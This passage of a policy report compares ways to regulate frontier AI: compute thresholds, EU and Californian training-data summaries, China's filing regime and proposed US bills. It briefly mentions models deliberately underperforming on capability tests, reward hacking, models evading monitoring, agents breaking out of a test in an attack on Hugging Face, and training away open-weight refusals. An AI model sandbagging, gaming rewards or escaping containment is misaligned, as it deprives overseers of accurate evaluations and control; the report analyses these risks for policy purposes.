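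Critics also worry that thresholds reward evasion. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional, the newsletter of Dean Ball, who co-wrote the 2025 proposal for entity-based regulation, argues that thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute. Cohere suggests that a company could have kept the share of biological data in a model just low enough to avoid the executive order's 10^23 threshold. For general models, this incentive is probably small compared with the financial savings. A developer that can train the same model with a tenth of the compute saves tens of millions of dollars, and would do so even if no law existed.

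Since the Claude figure includes post-training, the most likely explanation is that Anthropic now gets much more capability from each operation, with some help from distillation. A shortage of chips may also have kept training runs small across the industry. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. A training run of 10^27 operations would have taken at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025, and the company needed most of its chips to serve customers and run experiments.

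If so, the largest training runs may soon grow again. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next very large model, whose training the company has postponed to January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The threshold would certainly cover that model, but not the cheaper models that most customers use, which will keep improving.

### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

The effect of better training methods is easy to calculate. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take this many after *t* years:

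C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed falls tenfold in t = log 10 / log g years. This takes about 2.1 years if efficiency triples every year, and about 1.3 years if it improves sixfold.

Suppose some dangerous ability required 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order. About 3.1 years later, in December 2026, a developer could have produced it with 3 × 10^24 operations at the slower rate, or 4 × 10^23 at the faster one. Both figures are below even the European threshold. At the slower rate, a run just under 10^26 operations could now achieve what would have taken 3 × 10^27 in 2023, so a developer can get far beyond the 2023 frontier without becoming subject to the American laws.

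Annual revisions would help less than they seem to. Even if California set exactly the right threshold every January, it would be three to six times too high by the end of the year.

These rates are uncertain. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers that tried to measure efficiency, and no agreement on which test of performance to use or when in a model's development to apply it. The measured rate also depends on whether researchers use loss, which falls smoothly, or benchmark scores, which can jump. If efficiency only doubles each year, a tenfold reduction in the compute needed takes 3.3 years. Progress is also uneven. Nesov guesses from published charts that new methods gave Anthropic about a threefold gain in 2026, but other developers may have gained more or less.

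The formula also assumes that a given capability stays equally dangerous, but it may become less dangerous as hospitals and power companies repair their software and governments prepare for attacks. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how quickly a threshold might need to fall. They think raising the threshold could even make sense, because cheaper training brings more small companies under regulation, which is costly for them and the regulator.

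The problem also affects international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN discusses one such proposal, Plan A, which would publish improvements in training methods on the assumption that inspectors watched every cluster big enough to use them. If 10^26 operations or fewer are enough for a frontier model, a secret project needs fewer chips and is easier to hide. Nesov is less worried, because he thinks the most dangerous models still need more. He estimates that a model like Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and would still take 10^26 with the newest methods.

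### What could replace the threshold

Alternatives differ most clearly in which models they would cover. The table applies four triggers to hypothetical models. It assumes the largest training run so far used 10^27 operations and defines "large" developers as those with high revenue, as the state laws do.

| Hypothetical model | 10^26, as now | 10^25, large developers only | A tenth of the largest run | Developer's research spending |
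|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model from a large developer, 6 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start-up's first model, 3 × 10^26, little revenue | Yes, with lighter duties | No | Yes | If it spends enough |
| Small model that a large developer distilled, 5 × 10^24 | No | No | No | Yes |
| University's biology model, 10^23 | No | No | No | No |

The simplest change would be to lower the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. This would probably cover most of the Claude models that McCandlish described, and their developers already have to estimate compute against the same figure in Europe. It would also cost less than a tenfold cut suggests. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Lowering the threshold would therefore only about double the number of models, and the revenue test would exclude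 some of them. (If other developers have economised as Anthropic has, both forecasts may be too high.)

But after a tenfold cut, the threshold would be as outdated as it is now in only 1.3 to 2.1 years, as calculated above. In the forecast, the number of models also grows faster every year, so a regulator with a fixed staff would have less time for each one.

A threshold could instead move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model at the time. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but as the largest models grew, the threshold would rise further above the efficient Claude models that the current one already misses. If Anthropic or a competitor trained a model with 1.5 × 10^27 operations, for example, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10^26. Officials would also need to know how much compute the largest training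 run used, which developers often keep secret.

Cohere proposes a moving threshold based on capability, which would cover models that score in the top percentiles on regularly updated benchmarks. A high-scoring model would be covered even if it was trained with little compute. But a model's danger doesn't depend on its rank. If many models could help someone make a pathogen, a percentile rule would cover only the highest-scoring ones, and those would drop out as newer models overtook them.

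Direct tests for dangerous abilities avoid this, and would cover any model in the table, including the university's, if testing found it dangerous. They are closer to what the public cares about than any other measure here. Heim and Koessler give several reasons not to rely on them as the first step. A tester can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Small changes in a test's wording can change the results, a company can choose flattering tests, and a model may deliberately do badly. Tests are also expensive, so a law still needs a rule for deciding who must run them.

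OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested an intermediate measure between compute and capability tests. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers compare their pre-trained models' loss on text the models have not seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8. Unlike compute, loss reflects efficiency gains, because a developer with better methods reaches a lower loss with the same number of operations. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, posting in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, who considers loss much better than compute alone for this reason.

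Like a count of pre-training compute, loss misses the gains from post-training. A loss threshold of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. Loss also depends on the text used for the comparison and on how each model divides words into tokens, so a regulator would have to standardise both. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, values loss as a research tool but doubts that it is enough to base a limit on. He fears that developers would learn to manipulate it and rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He would combine benchmarks of finished models with tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors who work inside the company.

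That combination might suit a few cooperative laboratories. It would be hard to use as the legal test for whether a statute applies, because a developer would need to know whether it was covered before doing most of the development work.

Entity-based rules avoid the problem by first determining which companies are covered. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a law would cover a developer based on something like its spending on AI research, and the developer's duties could then extend to everything it builds. Anthropic could not escape such a law by training more efficiently, because its spending on experiments, failed runs and larger teacher models would count even if the final run was small. The approach also suits risks that come more from a company's conduct than from one model, such as poor security or the badly isolated tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

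The main weakness of a spending threshold is that it can miss a small company with a dangerous model. The cost of reaching a given capability falls even faster than the compute required, because chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost tenfold in about 1.6 years. A spending threshold would still cover the leading companies, which tend to spend whatever they can raise, but companies far below the threshold may soon be able to afford a capability that only the leaders can afford today. The university's biology model is a more extreme case of the same gap. No general trigger in the table covers it, so it would need its own rule, such as the lower threshold for biological data in Biden's order. Even that threshold applied only above 10^23 operations,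 and Heim and Koessler doubt that compute predicts the danger of specialised biological tools well.

California could fix much of the problem while keeping most of its current system. SB 53 uses 10^26 to decide both which companies it covers and which of their models need release and incident reports. The threshold still works reasonably well for choosing companies, because a company that builds several leading models will probably train at least one very large one. Legislators could change the rule for models, and require reports on any of a covered company's models that exceeds 10^25 or matches the capabilities of its models above 10^26. Anthropic would then have the same reporting duties for its efficient Claude models as for its larger ones, and a start-up that had never trained a very large model would have no new obligations.

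## Rules on training data in Europe and California

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models may fall below the American compute threshold, but two other laws still require the company to publish information about the models' training data. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models from roughly 10^23 FLOP, and California's AB 2013 has no compute threshold. Both laws apply when a developer offers its product to the public, and both require information about work it did months or years earlier.

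### What developers must disclose

In Europe, every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source developers, must publish a summary of its training content by the day the model goes on the market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary, which covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning.

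The detail a developer must give depends on where the data came from. It must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of its public data of that type, such as text or images. For scraped web data, it must name its crawlers (the programs that collect pages) and list the top 10 percent of domains by volume of content. Small firms can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For licensed data, such as a newspaper archive, the developer only has to disclose that it has licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. The Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about these licences because they signed them.

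The form asks for the amount of data only in very broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. Models trained on 20 trillion and 100 trillion tokens both fall into the top range. An outsider therefore can't use the summary to check a developer's compute figure, which depends on the number of tokens. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises these ranges for leaving "considerable room for ambiguity".

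The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems and services of any size, with narrow exemptions for security tools, aircraft systems and some defence systems. It lists twelve topics for developers to address but provides no form, so each developer decides how to present them.

| | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A general-purpose model goes on the EU market | A generative system, or a substantial change to one, becomes available to Californians |
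| Sources | Large public datasets and top web domains by name; other sources in general terms | A high-level summary, including the datasets' sources or owners |
| Amount of data | Three ranges for each type | Number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers |
| Copyright and personal data | How the developer respects copyright opt-outs; whether it used customers' data | Whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information |
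| Synthetic data | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market | Whether the developer used it |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None in the law itself |

California's law also covers more of the companies that adapt other people's models. Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* says that a "developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, and that fine-tuning can count if it materially changes how the system performs. In Europe, a company usually becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A start-up that fine-tunes a published model to give legal advice would therefore probably have to provide a data summary in California but not in Europe.

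### A duty about training that begins at release

California's *Civil Code section 3111*, which codifies AB 2013, requires developers to post documentation of their training data before making a system available to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. The decision to deploy triggers this requirement, but most of the compliance work falls on the staff who collect the training data.

California's law covers systems released since January 2022, more than two and a half years before Governor Newsom signed it, so some developers may no longer have records of their training data. The EU allows for this problem by giving providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to publish their training data summaries, and by letting them explain any gaps.

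These laws are easier to enforce because the duty applies when a model is released. California would struggle to inspect a training run in another country, but it can set conditions for products that its residents use. But neither law covers a model that never leaves the company. OpenAI's prototype in the Hugging Face attack would not have needed a data summary, whatever OpenAI had trained it on. When a summary is published, training is already over, and a rightsholder who objects can't simply have one book removed from the finished model.

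### What developers have published

Europe offers better evidence than California of what companies are willing to disclose, because a common form makes their answers comparable. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, divided the form into 242 checks and searched for summaries to grade. In January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began, they found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

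They did find four from much smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft. The best came from the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, for its Apertus models. It scored 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. Microsoft's document on its Phi-4 model scored 33 and 25 percent. Microsoft answered the form's question about whether it trained on public data only by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

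The Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, so the large companies faced no immediate penalty for waiting. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggested in March that they were taking advantage of this. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) supports that reading, since it is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began.

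The AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group where two of the January study's authors work, counted 39 summaries by 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Mondaq reports that the Commission sent its copyright requests later that month to companies that had neither published a summary nor joined its informal talks on compliance. The lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries. In August the lab had found only one Chinese provider with a summary, but the tracker now also includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

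Enforcement has made companies publish summaries of their training data, but it hasn't made the summaries much more specific. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on time, a day before the model went on the market, and earned the same grades as the GPT-5.2 summary, C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. OpenAI gives categories, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", in the field meant for a list of domains. The Commission's form has yes and no boxes for whether the company has licensed data from rightsholders, but OpenAI ticks a third box, "Other", which isn't on the form.

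A novelist who wants to know whether OpenAI used her website would learn almost nothing from this except the name of OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, which she could block in future. The Commission recommends that developers answer questions about particular domains, but they don't have to. The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether a particular work was in the training data.

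The tracker also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary and have none. They include GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has published a summary for the related GPT-5.6 Luna and may consider that enough. These are the lab's preliminary judgements and have no legal force. The lab's grades reflect how clearly and fully a company fills in the form. The researchers can't see the training data, so a complete but false summary could score well.

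Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare such documents to nutrition labels and argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. The comparison fits, but a shopper who dislikes what a label shows can decline to buy the product. The people with most at stake in a data summary are often not customers, and they need facts they can take to a lawyer or a regulator.

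### xAI's challenge to the California law

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, xAI argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that in January 2026 xAI asked the court to suspend the law during the case, claiming that disclosure would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection.

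In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, partly because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But to win on the property claim, xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish consisted of trade secrets, and the judge found its argument too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

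xAI's conduct in Europe weakens its case somewhat. The company has published a summary for Grok 4.5 under the AI Act, apparently without ruining its business. It could reply that the summary gives little away (the lab graded it C on both counts) and that California asks for other facts, such as the owners of datasets. This is the central difficulty with AB 2013. If a "high-level summary" can be as general as OpenAI's list of website types, it threatens no secrets, but it also tells the public very little. If it must be specific enough to be useful, the trade-secret argument becomes more serious.

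The court decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, which left open whether the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On 22 July 2026 the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI systems (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups joined Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of the state. The appeal was pending at that point, and AB 2013 remained in force.

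The free-speech claim could also affect SB 53, which works mainly by requiring developers to publish information. A broad ruling that California can't compel this kind of speech would put SB 53's requirements for safety frameworks and release reports at risk.

### Rules on what the data may contain

AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, but other laws determine whether using that data was legal. A developer whose datasets contain copyrighted books and personal information could therefore comply fully with AB 2013 by disclosing this.

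In Europe, copyright law limits the data that developers can collect for training. A 2019 directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining, which includes AI training, unless the rightsholder has opted out. A website can opt out by disallowing crawlers in a file called robots.txt. The opt-out is a structural rule on data because it applies during collection, even if the developer never releases a model.

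Rightsholders find the opt-out hard to enforce, because they first have to discover that a company ignored it. In a consultation that closed on 3 November 2026, the Commission asked about a central register of opt-outs, independent audits, and a presumption that a developer used a work unless it can show otherwise, according to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026). The presumption would probably change the most. Only the developer has the records, so it makes sense to give it the burden of proof. The Commission has not said which options it prefers.

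The EU's data protection rules protect individuals whose data a company uses. They require a legal basis for using personal data, including for training, and a company that publishes the training summary must still give those individuals the information the rules require. Neither these rules nor copyright law would stop a developer from training on openly licensed papers about how to make a virus more infectious.

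### Keeping dangerous biology out of a model

Proposals to restrict hazardous data include requiring developers to filter scientific papers on pathogens out of their training text and controlling access to the most dangerous datasets so that few developers obtain them. AB 2013 and the EU's template require neither measure. The template's questions about removing content concern illegal material, and papers on pathogens are usually legal.

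O'Brien and colleagues tested the first approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Their filter flagged documents containing suspect terms, then used a small language model to judge them. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on the topics used as proxies for weapons knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

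The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on as many as 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training, such as teaching a model to refuse, have usually failed within a few dozen steps of this kind of attack. The difference matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain, because removing a model's refusals can't expose material it never learned.

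The attack still used little compute. By the formula 6 × P × D, fine-tuning a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or seven hours on one H100 chip at the speed the Commission assumes. A state weapons programme, or even a well-funded group, could use thousands of times as much. The models were also tiny by frontier standards, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it did learn.

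The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool would. Filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to read and reason, so a developer that connects a filtered model to the web also needs safeguards on what the model retrieves. Data rules tend not to cover retrieval. The EU summary, for example, doesn't have to include material that a model looks up while people use it, unless the model learns from it.

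Even with these limits, a rule on hazardous data could cover models that other rules miss. A university's biology model trained with 10^23 operations uses a hundredth of the compute that triggers the EU's systemic-risk duties, and a rule based on the developer's spending would not cover it either. A rule triggered by the use of certain pathogen data would cover any model trained on that data, regardless of the model's size or the university's budget. The rule could also take effect before training, when the developer can still leave the data out, and its benefits would last after release.

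Synthetic data is the most obvious way around such a rule. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and from specialised models that it doesn't name. If an older model learned from dangerous papers, its output can include their content without citing them. The Commission foresaw a version of this problem for copyright. In its form, it asks about the training data of unreleased models that produce synthetic text, where rightsholders need that information. OpenAI's answer describes the purpose of its specialised models but not their training data. A rule on hazardous data would have to cover the output of older models as well as the original papers.

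Verification is harder still, because both existing laws rely on public disclosure, which doesn't suit dangerous material. A list of the papers that a developer removed would show anyone planning an attack what to read. Inspectors would have to examine the filter and the data in confidence, with enough expertise to notice what the filter had missed. They could also question the finished model about the forbidden topics, but it might answer poorly only because they had asked the wrong question.

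## China's approval of AI services offered to the public

Europe and California require developers to describe their training data to the public. China requires much more detail, but companies give it to officials, and only if they want to offer an AI service to people in mainland China. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. A company's decision to deploy triggers the rules, but many of the duties concern how it builds its model.

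### Who needs approval

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated by AGORA, covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including by selling access through a programming interface. It applies regardless of the model's size or the computation used to develop it.

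The Measures don't apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads this exemption as covering research and internal applications.

The April 2023 draft would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before launch. The final version requires one only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). The Measures don't define these terms. A chatbot open to anyone probably qualifies, while a tool that drafts maintenance notes for a factory probably doesn't. The wording suggests officials worry most about a service's influence on large numbers of people, and the tests reflect this concern.

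### From security assessment to filing number

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, contains the detailed tests and took effect in November 2025. It is formally only a recommendation, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing and registration. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists Baidu, DeepSeek and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei among the organisations that drafted the standard, so companies that take the tests helped to write them.

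For a new chatbot, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The company prepares a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 questions that might provoke unacceptable answers. It also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer.
2. The company, or an outside evaluator, uses these to assess the training data, the model and the safeguards around the service.
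3. The company applies through its local internet office, and the CAC completes the filing nationally. If the product only calls a model that another company has already filed, the local office registers it instead.
4. After launch, the company displays the model's name and filing number in the product.
5. It updates the keywords every week and the questions every month, and reassesses the model after any important upgrade.

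Article 17 also requires a separate filing for the algorithm, under older rules on recommendation systems.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing and local offices had registered 955 applications, according to the CAC's notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filings and 435 registrations for the end of 2025. In ten months, filings rose by two thirds and registrations more than doubled, which suggests that more companies are building on models that others have filed. These figures count products, most of which are far from the frontier.

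In practice, "filing" works as an approval rather than a notification. Apple began submitting parts of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to Chinese authorities in early 2025. The authorities paused the review that June, according to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*, which draws on Reuters. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reports that approval came only in July 2026, with Alibaba and Baidu as Apple's partners. Most foreign models, including those of OpenAI and Google, are officially unavailable in China. The standard sets pass marks for the tests, but the Measures set no deadline for officials to decide, so a company with good results still can't be sure when it may launch.

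### How the tests affect training

Article 7 of the Measures applies to pre-training as well as later training. Providers must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take steps to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse.

The standard turns some of these general duties into numbers.

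| What the evaluator checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | A random sample of no fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
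| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The limit on sources can exclude a lot of harmless text. If 6 percent of the sampled posts on a forum are unacceptable, the company is not allowed to collect any posts from that forum, including the acceptable ones. A company that plans to launch in China has to comply before training starts, so for that company the limit works much like a structural rule on data. The limit does not apply to a company that trains a model only for its own staff.

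The 90 percent pass mark for answers also affects training, because the standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces directly, before any other processing. A company therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers and can't pass simply by filtering its output.

China also checks copyright opt-outs more directly than Europe does. The standard forbids companies from collecting web pages whose owners have disallowed crawlers. Evaluators look for collection records in a sample of at least 1,000 scraped items, then check another 100 for material that the owner had barred from collection. But CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because its AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

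Sampling works well for common problems but usually misses rare ones. If one document in a million explained how to make a virus more infectious, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.4 percent chance of including it. The software check covers far more data but finds only what its keywords and classifiers are designed to detect.

The pass mark for answers has a similar weakness because it is an average. The standard lists 31 risks, and some need only 20 questions each in a bank of 2,000. A model could fail every question on one of those risks and still score 99 percent if it answered the rest acceptably. An average may be tolerable for a risk such as poor business ethics, but it would be a bad way to test whether a model will help with weapons.

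### The rules on AI companions

Since 15 July 2026, China has had additional rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules cover AI companions and virtual partners but exclude customer service, work assistants, education and scientific research when these involve no continuing emotional interaction. The rules supplement the 2023 Measures, so a companion app has to comply with both.

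The government was responding to concerns about dependence, especially among children. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 pupils led by Sun Hongyan of the China Youth and Children Research Center, nearly half turned to AI when something troubled them. The rules ban virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Providers must remind users that they are talking to AI, alert them to the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. If a user seems to be planning suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly notify a guardian or emergency contact.

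Providers must assess a service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These thresholds reflect how many people the service could affect.

Even these rules affect training. Providers must assess the safety of any synthetic data they use, and they need separate consent to train on sensitive personal information from users' conversations, unless another law allows it.

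Companies changed their products before the rules took effect. Several leading AI apps announced they would close their agent services by 15 July, and some moved them to separate apps, according to Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”*. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026), in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, found that EVE, MoMood and other platforms now asked adults for their name, identity-card number and an emergency contact. Some blocked minors from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. These measures protect children but considerably reduce adults' privacy, since people often tell these apps things they would not want linked to their identity.

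Fines under the rules themselves are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation harms someone's life or health. The power to suspend a service matters more. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing before listing it, which gives regulators a way to control small developers they might otherwise overlook.

Deciding which products the rules cover is harder. Mondaq suggests that a "work assistant" could fall within them if it remembers an employee's moods and expresses feelings across many conversations. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the definitions and the unclear position of different companies in the supply chain. It calls for separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and for risk testing in advance. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, told 钟 that a pop-up and a children's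 mode don't prove a platform has done enough. Regulators also need to ask whether its design encourages dependence.

### What a gate at release controls well

China's system is strongest on content that officials can recognise and test for. It would probably have dealt with Grok's sexualised images faster than European law did. Pornography and the unauthorised use of someone's likeness are on the standard's list of risks, so a provider would have had to test for them before launch. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. In serious cases officials can suspend the service without waiting for new legislation.

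The same powers also serve censorship, since they can be used to remove political criticism as efficiently as fake nudes. The first category of risk in the standard is content that violates "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. CSET's translation of the standard's 2024 predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, notes that some of the listed risks, such as bias and leaks of personal data, are widely recognised abroad, while others are specific to China's tightly censored internet.

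Under the standard, a model may refuse no more than 5 percent of the questions it should answer, which cover China's political system, history and culture, among other subjects. To satisfy the regulator, a company therefore has to train its model to give answers about China that officials accept, rather than have it refuse to discuss the country at all.

### What happens outside the gate

The Measures don't apply to a model that a company keeps for its own staff, however capable the model is. If a Chinese laboratory's agents broke out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July, the Measures would not have required anyone to assess the test beforehand, though other laws might apply.

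Whether the rules cover open weights is less clear. The Measures don't mention them, and the standard describes providers as offering a service through an interface, which doesn't obviously include publishing a file for download. Many Chinese developers run a public chatbot and also publish weights. If they publish the version they tested, it keeps its training to refuse certain requests but lacks the service's filters, keyword updates and monitoring staff, and anyone with the file can try to train the refusals away.

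The Measures also do not cover use abroad, because they protect the public in mainland China. A Chinese company can offer customers in Brazil a model it has never filed in China. But Article 20 lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

### Whether the system suits its purpose

Regulating release has clear advantages for the Chinese government. Article 3 gives "equal emphasis" to development and security, and Article 6 encourages work on algorithms, chips and computing infrastructure. Companies can experiment without asking permission, while the state controls which products reach a mass audience. The rules are also relatively easy to enforce, because a company that wants Chinese customers needs access to app stores and the domestic internet. Regulating at release also makes sense if the main danger is that a chatbot will spread forbidden ideas or mislead millions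 of people, since little of that harm can happen before it has users.

The argument fails for dangers that don't depend on a mass audience. A model can attack computers during a test, someone can steal its weights, and one user with a downloaded copy could cause a catastrophe. The standard's 31 risks don't explicitly include biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Some requests for help with weapons would presumably fall under broader entries on terrorism or national security. But the tests measure a model's answers, so a model that could explain how to make a pathogen passes if it refuses to do so.

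The Measures, the standard and the companion rules contain no compute threshold. The additions of 2025 and 2026 mostly extend the rules on data, content and user protection. Trial measures on AI ethics review, which ten ministries published in April 2026, come closest to imposing a duty before release. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, describe them as turning abstract principles into procedures that officials can check. According to Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review that work, and certain high-risk work affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs expert review. Because the work itself triggers these duties, rather than a public launch, they could cover research that the 2023 Measures exempt. The categories for expert review that the firm describes concern effects on people who use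 or encounter a system, not a model that escapes its developer's control.

China could extend its system to some catastrophic risks more easily than a country starting from nothing. Article 19 already lets inspectors demand confidential explanations of training data and algorithms, a power that a rule on hazardous biology would need. Regulators could add tests of dangerous abilities to the standard, with a separate pass mark for each so that a model could not pass on a good average despite a serious failure. To cover models that a company never releases, they would have to narrow the exemption in Article 2 or write a different rule. Either change would slow the private research that the Measures were designed to leave alone.

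## Bills in Congress to block dangerous models or slow their training

China requires approval before an AI service is released to the public but mostly doesn't regulate private research. The US Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but in 2026 lawmakers, the White House and Anthropic each proposed ways for the federal government to examine or stop a model, in some cases before training begins. The proposals differ most in which decisions they take from the developer, and in whether the government must prove that a model is dangerous or the developer must show that it is safe.

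### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which puts the company's June Advanced AI Framework into legislative language. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework covers developers of very large models whose annual revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* gives the compute threshold as 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's.

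Most of the duties resemble those in SB 53, but developers would report serious incidents to the Commerce Department instead of a state office. The main addition is regular review by outside evaluators registered with the department. A developer could pay its own evaluator if the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

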